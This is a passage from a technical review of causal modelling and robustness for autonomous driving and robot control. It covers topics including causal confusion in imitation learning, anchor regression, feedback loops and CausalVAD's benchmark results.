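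Researchers can use a simulator to try many actions in the same situation. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) records 13 futures for each of 606 situations in CARLA, one for the expert's own action and 12 for accelerating, braking, steering left and steering right at three strengths each. Each alternative action lasts 2.5 seconds, after which the expert takes over again. Khanzada and colleagues do not claim to measure exact causal effects. They replay each route from the start instead of restoring a saved state, so hidden details of the simulation may differ between runs.

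Their results also show that training data covering the actions does not by itself make a model safe to act on. A model trained on this data ranked the 13 actions better than a fixed preference order based on the training data. But when the team added a safety rule that allowed for the model's errors in predicting distances to other road users, the rule rejected every alternative to the expert's action.

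### Do the internal variables match real ones?

In the cut-in model, an engineer decided what B means. A neural network trained on video learns its own internal variables, which may not match real quantities even when the network predicts well.

Suppose a car is p metres from the centre of its lane and drives e metres per second above its target speed. Two separate controllers correct these errors, so that at each step

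p′ := 0.9 · p

e′ := 0.5 · e

Neither variable affects the other. Now suppose a network stores a = p + e and b = e instead. Adding metres to metres per second makes no physical sense, but nothing stops a network from doing it. Its update rules are

a′ := 0.9 · a − 0.4 · b

b′ := 0.5 · b

The network predicts every recording perfectly, but its graph has an arrow from b to a that matches no causal link in the car. If p = 1 and e = 2, the network stores a = 3 and b = 2. If an engineer assumes b is the speed error and sets it to zero, a stays at 3, which now means p = 3, so the edit shifts the car's modelled position two metres sideways.

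Yang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *InfluenceField*, prove that this problem is general. Any smooth, reversible remixing of the internal variables, with a matching change to the update rule, fits the recordings equally well, and it can add or remove arrows. Their model, InfluenceField, answers questions about videos. It divides the picture into a grid of locations and learns how the state of each one affects the others. Their main theorem gives four conditions under which interventions remove the ambiguity:

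1. The model predicts the next state without error from every possible state when nobody intervenes.
2. For every location, the training data include interventions that start from every possible state.
3. After each intervention, editing the matching internal variable and running the model forward gives the correct next state without error.
4. The edited internal state and the internal state that represents the real intervention lead to different next states unless they are identical.

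The theorem also assumes that the internal state is a smooth and reversible function of the real state, that each intervention changes only one internal variable, and that the engineer knows which one. Under these assumptions, each internal variable depends on exactly one real variable, and the model's graph is the true graph. The theorem does not determine the scale of each variable, so the network may store lane position in metres, in feet or on some curved scale.

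The lane example shows how the proof works. A real intervention that sets the speed error to zero leaves the car 1 metre from the centre, so after one step the correct value of a is 0.9. Editing b alone gives 2.7, which violates the third condition. That condition requires the network's edit to produce the same internal state as the real intervention, and the fourth condition ensures that a wrong edit is detected. Because the edit changes only b, a cannot depend on the speed error. Repeating the argument for each variable separates them all.

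Yang, Wang and Huang state that attention by itself "carries no causal semantics", so a causal graph can't simply be read from a network's attention weights, which determine how strongly each location draws on the others. They show that for many linear systems, a model with no arrows between different variables fits recordings made without interventions just as well as the true model does. Even their theorem identifies the graph of the complete update rule, not of the attention weights, because information also travels through another part of the network.

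No finite dataset can meet the theorem's conditions exactly. For linear systems, a single intervention on each variable is enough to determine the graph under ideal conditions, but skipping one variable generally leaves part of the graph undetermined. In a linear simulation with 64 locations and a known graph, the method did little better than chance without interventions and recovered the graph almost exactly when interventions covered every location. This supports the theory, but there is no comparable way to intervene on every part of a road scene.

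### Systems built from explicit causal models

Engineers can avoid the matching problem by defining the variables themselves. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Use in Autonomous Embodied Systems* (Howard and Kunze, 2024) presents a driving model built this way from about 200 variables, most of which perform a simple operation such as a sum or a product. Separate modules describe a moving body, a front-wheel-drive car, the speed and steering controllers, a planner, and the forces between vehicles.

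Joining the modules required a new kind of variable, called a "socket". An ordinary structural causal model fixes in advance which variables come from outside, but the force on a body is an outside input when the body is modeled alone and a result of the motor when the body is part of a car. A socket draws its value from a default distribution until an engineer plugs in a variable from another module. The model also describes a single time step and reuses it, because a model with a separate copy of that step for every moment would grow without limit.

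Howard and Kunze used interventions to analyse an imagined crash. A red car overtakes a blue one, an oncoming green car speeds up, and the red and green cars collide. Removing either the overtaking or the acceleration prevents the collision, so both were necessary. This does not establish who was to blame, which also depends on traffic law and what each driver could see. Howard and Kunze demonstrated the method only on this scene and did not measure its accuracy.

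*CAR-DESPOT* (Cannizzaro and Kunze, 2023) uses interventions to plan a robot's actions around a hidden confounder. A simulated robot crosses a small grid, and at one position a fluctuating magnet turns its heading by 90 degrees in 20% of cases. The magnet also affects the robot's reflexes, so the robot tries to move up 85% of the time when its heading is wrong and 5% of the time otherwise. About four in five of its recorded attempts to move up therefore happened with a wrong heading, and the recorded success probability is 0.19. If the planner chooses the move regardless of the magnet, the probability is 0.72.

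The robot cannot sense the magnet during its mission, so the method assumes that a survey team measured the disturbance beforehand. The causal planner, which uses interventional probabilities, took the short route past the magnet in all 100 runs, while a planner using observed probabilities strongly preferred a longer route. The evidence that the causal planner gets better results is weaker. With the learned model, it reached the goal 53 times and the other planner 42 times, with average rewards of 21.9 and 0.7 and standard errors of 9.2 and 7.7. With an exact model, the average rewards were 15.5 and 10.8, a difference well within the error. The grid has only 12 states, and the planner had 150 seconds for each move, far too long for a moving robot. Cannizzaro and Kunze add that interventional probabilities do not always give the best plan, because a counterfactual method could use the information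 about the magnet contained in the robot's own reflex.

The SimCARS systems use counterfactuals to find out which drivers in real traffic influenced each other. The first version, from *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (Howard and Kunze, 2023), intervenes in simulation to avoid experiments on the road. *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions* (Howard, 2025) defines the target as causal necessity. One driver's action was necessary for another's if the second would not have happened without the first. Since nobody can observe a driver's reasoning, the method assumes that drivers choose actions that are good for them, then checks whether the second action would still have been a good choice without the first.

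*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) describes the second version. The system estimates from a single decision how much a driver cares about speed, distance, lane changes and avoiding collisions. It then plans for that driver twice, once in the recorded scene and once in a scene where the other driver never acted, and reports a causal link if the plans differ. In one motorway example, a car on the main road speeds up just before another merges. The system predicts that without that acceleration, the merging car would have had to slow down or risk a collision.

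On 115 scenes from drone recordings of German motorways, the system found 83.5% of the links and had an F1 score of 0.768 (1 means no missed or false links). One variant of the first version scored higher. Howard and colleagues assumed the correct answers, counting two neighbouring cars in the same lane as linked and all other pairs as unlinked. The score therefore measures whether the system picks out the right pair, not whether its imagined alternative is realistic. In a separate example, the system reported a link that probably existed, but in the plans behind it a car veered off the road both with and without the other driver's action.

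## When does the promised stability fail?

The case for causal predictors depends on four assumptions: the model's inputs measure every true cause accurately, the graph's arrows are correct, the graph has no loops, and the mechanism behind the output stays the same. Any of these assumptions can be false on a road.

### Noisy readings of a true cause

In the braking example, with hazard X₁, braking Y and lamp X₂, the model that predicted Y from X₁ alone had a mean squared error of 1, but only because its input was the exact value of X₁. Suppose its input is instead a sensor reading W := X₁ + M, where M is independent noise of variance 1.

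The causal predictor must now use W in place of X₁. It is off by U_Y − M, so its error doubles to 2. The predictor that also uses the lamp, 0.5W + 0.5X₂, is off by 0.5U_Y − 0.5M − 0.5U₂, so its error is 0.75.

A formula from Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, explains the gap. If independent noise of variance σₖ² reaches each input k after training, the squared error of a linear predictor with weights bₖ rises by

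Σₖ σₖ² · bₖ²

A weight of 1 on a single reading passes on all of its noise variance, while a weight of one half passes on only a quarter. Even if the lamp reading picked up as much extra noise as the hazard reading, the mixed predictor's error would be 1, half the causal predictor's. Ridge regression, which penalises large squared weights and uses no causal information, is the best linear method against this kind of disturbance.

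Redundancy can also come from a second hazard sensor. Averaging two independent sensors lowers the causal predictor's error from 2 to 1.5. This is still twice the mixed predictor's error of 0.75, because the lamp also carries information about the driver's own variation, U_Y. But if the lamp sticks at 4, the mixed predictor's error rises to 5.5, while the error from averaging the two hazard sensors stays at 1.5.

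Retraining on the noisy hazard readings makes the model rely more on the lamp, which is the spurious input. The best weights become 0.2 on W and 0.6 on the lamp, with an error of 0.6. If the lamp then sticks at 4, the error rises to about 7.4.

Leaving out the lamp and retraining on W alone gives a weight of 0.5 and an error of 1.5. This weight depends on how much hazards vary, so it is not invariant. If their variance rises from 1 to 4, a weight of 0.5 gives an error of 2.25, while a weight of 1 gives an error of 2.

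*Causal Dantzig* (2017) shows how to recover the true effect from such data, provided that the measurement noise has the same distribution in every environment. Between the two environments, the covariance of reading and braking rises from 1 to 4, and the variance of the reading rises from 2 to 5. Both rise by 3, so the ratio of the changes is 1, which is the real effect of the hazard. An engineer needs this number to predict how a more severe hazard would affect braking, even though it is the worse weight for predicting braking from one noisy reading in the first environment.

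### Unobserved parents

A driver may brake for something that the model has no input for, such as a pedestrian whom a parked van hides from the camera. Write C for the observed parents of Y and H for the hidden one. In environment e,

pₑ(Y | C) = Σₕ p(Y | C, h) · pₑ(h | C)

The relation between braking and what the camera sees depends on the driver's mechanism and on how often hidden causes occur. The mechanism stays the same, but the frequency of hidden causes may differ between a school street and a motorway. The relation can therefore change even if no driver behaves differently.

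If the hidden cause also affects an observed input, the data may not determine the causal effect. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, gives two linear models that produce identical observations but have different effects. A simpler pair shows the same problem. In the first model, X has variance 2 and Y := 0.5X plus noise of variance 1.5. In the second, X has no effect on Y, and each is the sum of a shared hidden cause of variance 1 and its own independent noise of variance 1. If all variables are normally distributed, no amount of observational data can distinguish the two models, but setting X to 4 raises Y by 2 in the first and does not change Y in the second.

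Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, use missing parents to explain a puzzle: in practice, predictors restricted to causal or invariant inputs often do no better than predictors that use everything, even on test data quite unlike the training data. Their main example has an observed parent C₂ and an unobserved parent C₁:

Y := C₁ + C₂ + noise

X := C₁ − C₂ + noise

All the independent terms have variance 1. X does not affect Y, but it works as a proxy for C₁, since X + C₂ equals C₁ plus noise. For predictors fitted to undisturbed data, the mean squared errors are:

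| Change after training | C₂ alone | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| The average of C₁ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| X gains noise of variance 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| C₁ gains noise of variance 8 | 10 | 3.5 |

The proxy helps in three rows and hurts in one, so no fixed choice of inputs is best in every row. Zuo and Wang's method chooses the inputs again in each new environment. It first fits a predictor for every subset of the inputs on the pooled training data and measures how well each predictor does in each training environment. It then learns a rule that uses summaries of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations, to pick a subset. The rule needs no outcomes from the new environment.

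They tested the method on 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., using four weather inputs and treating each day as an environment. Its mean squared error was 33.78, compared with 35.08 for least squares on all four inputs. Invariant causal prediction (Peters and colleagues) selected no inputs, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.44. A more flexible method that adjusts every weight to the day's weather summary had the lowest error, 30.37.

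On census incomes from the US states and Puerto Rico, the adaptive method lost almost all its advantage over least squares. Its error was 0.6140, compared with 0.6165 for least squares, and this difference was well within the variation between test groups. The flexible method did about as well with a learned summary. With a fixed summary, its error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.78 for least squares, because Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states.

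The last two rows of the table show a limit of all such methods. Extra noise in X and extra noise in C₁ produce exactly the same distribution of inputs but require opposite choices, so someone has to know which of the two is likely. The method also needs a batch of inputs before it can choose, but a car that leaves a tunnel into low sun has to make its next prediction before it can collect that batch.

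### Wrong arrows

Suppose braking depends on two hazards, a pedestrian P and a cyclist C, through Y := P + C + U_Y, and the engineer's graph omits the arrow from C. If the two hazards are independent with variance 1, the model's average squared error rises from 1 to 2, but the error is much larger in the dangerous cases. When the cyclist hazard reaches 5, the predicted braking is 5 too low, and changing the cyclist input has no effect on the prediction. The model would therefore get a perfect score on a test that disturbs this input and checks whether the output stays steady.

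The omission can also distort the weight on the other hazard. If pedestrians and cyclists appear together with a correlation of 0.5, the fitted weight on P rises from 1 to 1.5. The model then brakes 50% too hard for a pedestrian alone and still doesn't brake for a cyclist alone. Zuo and Wang warn of a related effect when engineers force a known cause into every predictor. If that cause correlates with a missing one, its weight partly reflects the missing cause's effect, and the predictor can do worse in environments where the two are no longer correlated.

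More data will shrink the weight of a wrongly included arrow if the input is irrelevant, but not if it is spurious, like the brake lamp. Training can therefore correct some wrongly included arrows, but it can never restore an omitted one. For a possible hazard, where the evidence for leaving it out is weak, including the arrow is usually the safer mistake. Only experiments with deliberately corrupted masks can show how much either mistake degrades a trained network's performance.

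A missing arrow in a causal graph implies that certain variables are independent, so data can sometimes show that an arrow was wrongly left out. In the light-tunnel experiment, the graph that Kühne and colleagues first considered implied that the sensors were independent given the colour settings. They tested this and rejected it at the 1 per cent level in most training environments. The device's makers had warned that an absent arrow in their published graph did not rule out an effect.

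Sensor noise can make these tests misleading. In the braking example, the hazard and the lamp are independent once the braking is known. If the log records braking with noise of variance 1, a partial correlation of about 0.32 remains between them, and an algorithm searching for the graph would report a link that does not exist. Blom, Klimovskaia and colleagues point out in *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018) that such algorithms usually assume error-free measurement. They derive an upper limit on the noise variance from the covariances of the measured variables and use it to correct the tests.

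### A shift in the outcome's own mechanism

Suppose drivers in another city brake 2 units harder at every hazard level, so that Y := X₁ + 2 + U_Y. With accurate readings, the causal predictor's error rises from 1 to 5. The error of the predictor that also uses the lamp rises only from 0.5 to 1.5, because the lamp responds to how hard the driver brakes. Christiansen and colleagues exclude such changes from their theory, so the minimax result does not apply here.

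Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, give a similar example with a hidden confounder. X₁ affects Y with a weight of 1, and Y has a negative effect on X₂. All three variables shift between the two training environments. The causal weights on X₁ and X₂ are 1 and 0, but as the method puts more emphasis on stability, its weights approach 0.44 and −0.92, so the most stable predictor relies mainly on X₂, which is an effect of Y.

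Berarducci and colleagues' method needs data from two environments and finite second moments (averages of squares and products), but no causal graph. It minimises the average error plus a penalty based on how the second moments differ between the environments. They prove that the resulting linear predictor has the smallest worst-case error over every new distribution whose second moments stay within a certain bound. A stronger penalty widens the bound in the directions in which the training environments differed.

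In the braking example, the predictor's weights depend on those directions. If the lamp reads 2 too high in the second environment, the weights approach 1 on the hazard and 0 on the lamp as the penalty grows. If drivers brake harder by 2 instead, they approach 0 on the hazard and 1 on the lamp. Each limiting predictor has an error of 1 however large the kind of shift it was trained on becomes, but it fails under the other kind. For example, the predictor with all its weight on the lamp has an error of 17 when the lamp reads 4 too high.

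### Feedback through the controller

A controller that steers the wheeled robot by its position reading lets position errors reach the heading. Let the robot drive along the line y = 0 at 1 metre per second and steer by

ω := −(y + b) − 2θ

where b is the error in the position reading. If b is half a metre, the first command is to turn at −0.5 radians per second. After one second the heading is off by about 0.19 radians, and the robot eventually settles half a metre to the side of the line, where the faulty reading is zero. Once the controller is part of the system, the derivative of θ′ with respect to y is −0.1 instead of 0. The three motion equations remain correct throughout.

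The same loop also reduces the effect of errors in the motion model. On ice, where the robot turns half as fast as commanded, an accurate position reading lets it keep steering until it is back on the line. The 41-centimetre error in the earlier ice example built up under a fixed command, without this correction. A stability claim about the model alone covers neither this correction nor the way the loop passes sensor errors into variables that the graph had kept separate.

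A spurious input can also become part of a feedback loop. When the imitating network drives, the lamp shows the network's own braking from the previous step. If the network's braking is 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂, where X₁ is the hazard and X₂ is the lamp, and the hazard jumps from 0 to 4, then without noise the network brakes at 2, then 3, then 3.5, while the causal predictor brakes at 4 immediately.

Loops can also include other people. Kühne and colleagues cite research on car insurers that monitor drivers for a limited period to set their premiums. The drivers changed their behaviour while monitored, which made the insurers' predictions worse. Kühne and colleagues allow people to respond to a predictor, but their timing condition requires that no intervention depend, directly or indirectly, on its own result. A controller meets this condition if each command uses only earlier readings and the model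 gives every time step its own variables.

### Simultaneous reactions

Other road users may react within a single time step. Imagine two cars merging into one lane, where each driver brakes less when the other brakes more:

B₁ := U₁ − 0.5 · B₂

B₂ := U₂ − 0.5 · B₁

If the first driver becomes more cautious and U₁ rises by 1, the second driver brakes less, so the first brakes even harder. B₁ eventually settles about 1.33 higher and B₂ about 0.67 lower. A graph that keeps only the arrow from the first car to the second predicts changes of 1 and −0.5.

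Learning from recordings is harder as well. Setting B₁ from outside deletes the first equation, and each unit increase in B₁ then changes B₂ by −0.5. But if U₁ and U₂ are independent with equal variance, regressing B₂ on B₁ in the recorded data gives −0.8. The estimates differ because the second driver's noise, U₂, reaches B₁ through the loop. This violates the assumption that a variable's noise is independent of its parents, even though there is no hidden confounder.

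If each driver compensates fully for the other, both factors of 0.5 become 1, and the equations require B₁ + B₂ to equal both U₁ and U₂. The equations have no solution when U₁ and U₂ differ. When U₁ and U₂ are equal, any division of the braking between the two cars fits, so the model cannot predict which driver gives way.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues allow loops in their linear models as long as the equations have exactly one solution. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) looks for stable sets of inputs in systems with feedback loops and hidden variables. For a vehicle, it is simpler to use a time step shorter than the drivers' reaction time, so each driver responds only to what the other did earlier. The graph then has no loops, but the planner needs more steps to look equally far ahead, and each step can add error.

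### The price of caution

Even when every premise holds, a predictor built for arbitrarily large disturbances loses accuracy under small ones. Anchor regression lets the engineer choose a compromise. An anchor is a measured variable that nothing else in the model affects, such as the city where a recording was made. The method splits the prediction error into the part that the anchor can predict and the rest, and multiplies the squared size of the first part by a number γ. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the method approaches the causal weights if the anchor influences Y only through the inputs and has no link to hidden causes.

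In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the anchor A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and H is a hidden cause:

X := A + H + noise

Y := X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have variance 1. In a new environment, a constant shift t replaces A. A predictor with weight b on X then has the error

1 + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² · (1 + t²)

The causal weight is 1. Least squares gives 1.67, and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29.

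| Shift t | Causal | Least squares | Anchor, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3.22 | 4.02 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.67 | 4.10 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.35 |
| 3 | 5 | 7.22 | 4.76 |
| 5 | 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 |

The causal predictor beats least squares only when the shift is more than twice as large as those in training, and it beats this version of anchor regression only when the shift is more than about 3.5 times as large. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression has the smallest worst-case error for shifts up to a size set by γ, in the directions the anchor moved the training data. In another of their examples, where the hidden cause itself shifts, the causal predictor did worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift.

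Choosing γ requires some idea of how large future shifts will be. In Zuo and Wang's bicycle test, cross-validation selected γ = 1 every time, so anchor regression became ordinary least squares. Christiansen and colleagues show that, in their setting, if another predictor has a worst-case error no higher than that of the causal function, the mean squared difference between the two is at most four times the variance of ξ, the part of the outcome that the inputs do not cause. When that variance is small, there is little to gain by departing from the causal function.

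*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) introduces the stable blanket, which improves accuracy by keeping the effects of the outcome that no disturbance can reach. Suppose a model predicts another driver's braking, and radar measures that car's deceleration as R := Y + U_R, where the noise U_R has variance 1. If nothing disturbs the radar, 0.5X₁ + 0.5R has an error of 0.5 whatever happens to the lamp. This is half the error of predicting from the hazard alone. A model that decides its own car's braking cannot improve its accuracy this way, because there is no deceleration to measure until the car has braked.

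The stable blanket can be too cautious as well. Kühne and colleagues construct a case in which Y is a fair coin toss and X₁ copies it. An opponent controls a switch that can make the copy wrong with some fixed probability, say 10 per cent. Because X₁ depends on the switch, the stable blanket excludes it and always predicts one half, with a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses X₁ has an error of at most 0.09. Excluding everything downstream of a possible disturbance makes sense when the disturbance can be strong, but here it can only be weak.

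### Robust abstractions

*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) applies bounded caution to whole causal models. A causal abstraction maps a detailed model to a coarser one, for example from motor currents and wheel speeds to a robot's forward speed and turning rate. The map is exact if intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same distribution as making the matching intervention in the coarse model. Earlier learning methods assumed a single fixed distribution of the noise terms. Felekis and colleagues instead choose the map with the smallest worst-case error across noise distributions within a set distance of the observed ones.

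Both models must have additive noise, no hidden confounders and graphs without loops. The experiments also took as known both graphs, the possible interventions and how the interventions in one model matched those in the other. The map between the models is linear. The theory gives a distance within which the true noise distribution lies with high probability, but with six variables, halving that distance takes about 64 times as much data.

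In the linear simulations, the non-robust version of the method was slightly more accurate on clean data, and the robust version was more accurate once enough of the test data contained added noise. In a nonlinear simulation, the robust version was better even on clean data. On fully corrupted images of coloured digits, its error was 215 with the distance used in the theory and 48 with the best of the distances tried, compared with 471 for the best competing method. On battery-manufacturing data, the errors were 297 for the robust version and 320 for the non-robust one, but with standard deviations of about 150, this is weak evidence that the robust version is better.

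Felekis and colleagues also trained linear models and tested them on data from nonlinear equations, where the robust method again performed better. Those equations kept the original causal graph, so the test doesn't show how the method performs when the graph is missing an arrow.

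## How much does causal structure help in autonomous driving?

Several research groups have built driving systems around causal structure, mainly to stop a network from relying on inputs like the brake lamp. How much the structure can help depends on why the network relies on those inputs, and researchers disagree about the cause.

### More information, worse driving

An extra input can make a network that imitates an expert driver fit the expert's recordings better but drive worse. de Haan and colleagues took this as the telltale sign of causal confusion, in which a network treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as the cause of that action. They point to an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V, where two networks of the same design learned to drive from overhead images, but only one also received the car's recent path.

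| | With past path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The past path reveals what the driver was doing a moment ago, which nearly always predicts what the driver does next.

de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in five simulated tasks by showing the network the expert's previous action. In the game Pong, they printed it as a digit in the corner of the screen. The network that saw the digit predicted held-out recordings better and played worse.

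Their remedy is to search for the right causal graph. Each of the n input variables may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. They train a single network on all of them by blanking out random inputs and giving the network a record of which ones are blank. They then compare the graphs, either by running the network under different graphs and recording its total reward, or by asking the expert what to do in the situations where the graphs disagree most.

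The search found the correct graph in two of the tasks, MountainCar and Hopper. Tens of trial runs were enough, whereas a competing method without a graph needed about 1,500 to do as well on Hopper. In Pong, the inputs that the method rejected appeared, by eye, to contain the digit but not the ball or the paddles. Expert queries did not help in the Atari games. The search works less well when the inputs don't correspond to separate quantities. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's variables together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

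They did not test the remedy on driving. On a real road, a trial run with the wrong graph could end in a crash.

### Feedback or a hidden cause?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) rejects the causal diagnosis and attributes the fault to covariate shift, meaning that the network meets a different mix of inputs in use than in training. The shift comes from feedback, since the network's actions affect its later inputs. A small mistake leads to a situation the expert rarely visited, where the network is more likely to make another.

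Suppose the network chooses wrongly in a fraction ε of the expert's situations. Over a drive of T steps, the expected number of wrong steps can be as high as T²ε. If the network had the same error rate in the situations its own driving creates, the limit would be Tε. For a drive of 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the first limit is all 1,000 steps and the second is one.

Spencer and colleagues' objection concerns what counts as confounding. De Haan and colleagues describe the previous state and action as a common cause of the present state and the expert's next action. In their experiments, however, the network could observe all of these variables. Spencer and colleagues argue that the network therefore learns the same relation that an experiment would reveal. Ordinary imitation would learn the expert's rule if it had unlimited recordings covering every situation and a network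 flexible enough to represent that rule. They therefore attribute imitation's failures to limited data or an unsuitable network.

The brake lamp shows how limited data can cause the fault even if nothing is hidden. Suppose a camera records 10 frames per second, the lamp shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier, and the driver brakes for three seconds in every minute. The lamp and the braking disagree in only two of the 600 frames recorded each minute, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. A network that copies the lamp is right 99.7 per cent of the time but never starts to brake. Those two frames per minute are the only evidence in the recordings against copying the lamp.

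Spencer and colleagues tried plain imitation on seven standard control tasks, with 25 expert runs for each. The network scored 3,258 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554, and it came within the expert's normal variation on nearly every task. They also report that earlier experiments in which imitation failed, including those of de Haan and colleagues, gave reasonable results when repeated with better optimisation and other networks. This weakens the evidence from those simulated tasks, but it tells us less about driving, because Spencer and colleagues consider the tasks too easy to reproduce the compounding errors of real systems. Imitation already did too well on these tasks for them to demonstrate their own remedy, which uses a simulator to find the situations the network will meet and gives those more weight in training.

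They accept that a hidden common cause would produce poor driving even with unlimited data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard in the brake-lamp example as such a cause. The two diagnoses therefore differ over whether the network's inputs contain what the driver reacted to. If the camera shows the pedestrian clearly, more data and a better network should reduce the reliance on the lamp. If a parked van hides the pedestrian, the lamp carries information that the rest of the image lacks, and the network will keep using it.

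In November 2026, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* added a case in which a shortcut survives unlimited data although nothing is hidden. A large, fixed model proposes a robot action a_b, and a human operator sometimes overrides it with another action a_h. A small network learns the correction

Δ = a_h − a_b

If the small network receives a_b as an input, it can produce the second term, −a_b, by copying that input and changing the sign. It then has to learn a_h, the operator's entire action, from the camera images. By the paper's theorem, this is equivalent to imitating the operator from scratch, because adding a_b to any solution of the correction problem gives a solution of the imitation problem. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the large model alone succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time. Adding a correction network raised the success rate to 95 per cent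 when the network did not receive a_b, but lowered it to 40 per cent when it did.

The theorem shows that more data does not remove the shortcut, but not that the shortcut must do harm. With unlimited data, imitating the operator from scratch would work well. The harm in the experiment came from making a small network learn a whole skill from a few takeovers, which is close to Spencer and colleagues' explanation. The theorem also does not apply to the brake lamp, because it requires one of the inputs to be a term in the target itself, and the lamp is not.

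### Sensitivity to irrelevant road users

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, measured how much driving models depend on road users that should not matter. Five people watched each 20-second recording from Waymo's self-driving cars and marked every road user that might influence the car. A road user counted as relevant if any of the five marked it, and on average only 13 per cent of road users were relevant. The researchers then deleted the others from the scene and used several forecasting models to predict the car's path again.

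The error is the distance between the recorded path and the closest of a model's six predictions. On average, the deletion changed a scene's error by 0.07 to 0.23 metres, or 25 to 38 per cent of the model's original average error.

These percentages include cases where the forecast improved as well as cases where it got worse. For MultiPath++, the model with the largest percentage, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, and the forecast improved in 43 per cent of scenes. The models also distinguished relevant road users from irrelevant ones to some extent. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted relevant road users, the error changed by an average of 0.145 metres, compared with 0.051 metres when they deleted the same number of irrelevant ones.

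Some of the remaining sensitivity may be reasonable. The labelling instructions asked people to mark only the car directly in front in a queue, although a car braking further ahead gives an earlier warning. Parked cars also show where the road runs. After the deletion, some forecasts broke the rules of the road map, and Roelofs and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had been inferring the drivable area from other vehicles. Nearly empty scenes may also have been rare in training.

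Enlarging the training set and randomly deleting stationary road users during training both reduced sensitivity without a causal graph. For one model, the deletions cut the average shift from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and the ordinary forecasting error from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. The deletion method assumes that stationary road users seldom matter, and it builds that assumption into the training data instead of the network's design.

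### How CausalVAD works

*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the causal structure inside the planner. It builds on VAD, an existing system that converts camera images into a bird's-eye grid of features. VAD extracts vectors called queries from the grid, which represent objects, parts of the map and other road users. Another query represents the ego car and produces its path for the next three seconds.

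In Tang and colleagues' causal graph, information flows from images to bird's-eye features, and from those to the object and map queries. Those two determine the queries for other road users, and the ego car's plan depends on the road users and the map. Tang and colleagues use the graph to locate possible confounding. For example, if other cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections, the planner could learn to slow down at every intersection, even an empty one, and react sluggishly to a car that brakes elsewhere.

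The method has four steps:

1. **Collect.** Run a trained VAD model over the training data and save its queries.
2. **Cluster.** Sort the saved queries into 10 object clusters, 3 map clusters and 6 road-user clusters. The centres of these clusters form a fixed dictionary of driving contexts.
3. **Estimate the context.** In a new network, compare each query S with the entries of a dictionary and combine the entries that match it into a vector C. This is the part of the query that the context is supposed to explain.
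4. **Subtract.** Replace S with S − G ⊗ C. The gate G contains a learned number between 0 and 1 for each component, and ⊗ multiplies component by component.

Object queries and road-user queries use the map dictionary. Map queries use the object dictionary before the network predicts what other road users will do, and the road-user dictionary before it plans. A similar subtraction corrects the classification scores for objects and map elements. Tang and colleagues then train the whole network from scratch with VAD's original loss.

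CausalVAD was tested on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. Its planning error, the average distance between the planned and recorded paths, was 0.54 metres, compared with 0.74 for VAD-tiny, the small version of VAD on which it is built. Its collision rate was 0.11 per cent, compared with 0.44. Both models did worse on turns, which are much rarer than straight driving in the data, but CausalVAD's error increased less, from 0.55 metres when driving straight to 0.69 on turns, compared with 0.75 and 1.07 for VAD-tiny.

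These are large improvements over the baseline for only 4 per cent more parameters. Other systems in the same comparison still beat CausalVAD on each measure. ORION had an error of 0.34 metres, and BridgeAD had a collision rate of 0.08 per cent. When Tang and colleagues added their modules to SparseDrive, a stronger planner, the error fell from 0.58 to 0.53 metres and the collision rate from 0.08 to 0.06 per cent.

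### When the speed reading is wrong

Tang and colleagues also corrupted the ego car's speed reading, because they suspect planners copy the car's past motion instead of reacting to the road. They multiplied the reading by 0, 0.5 or 1.5, or set it to 100 metres per second. The table gives the average error in metres and, in brackets, its ratio to the error with a correct reading.

| Speed reading | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
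|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| × 0 | 6.94 (9.4) | 4.80 (8.9) |
| × 0.5 | 3.80 (5.1) | 2.84 (5.3) |
| × 1.5 | 4.08 (5.5) | 3.26 (6.0) |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 (24.7) | 6.01 (11.1) |

CausalVAD has the smaller error in every row, but it also started with a smaller error. Relative to each model's starting error, halving the reading or raising it by half increases CausalVAD's error slightly more than the baseline's. The relative increases differ clearly only when the reading is 100 metres per second.

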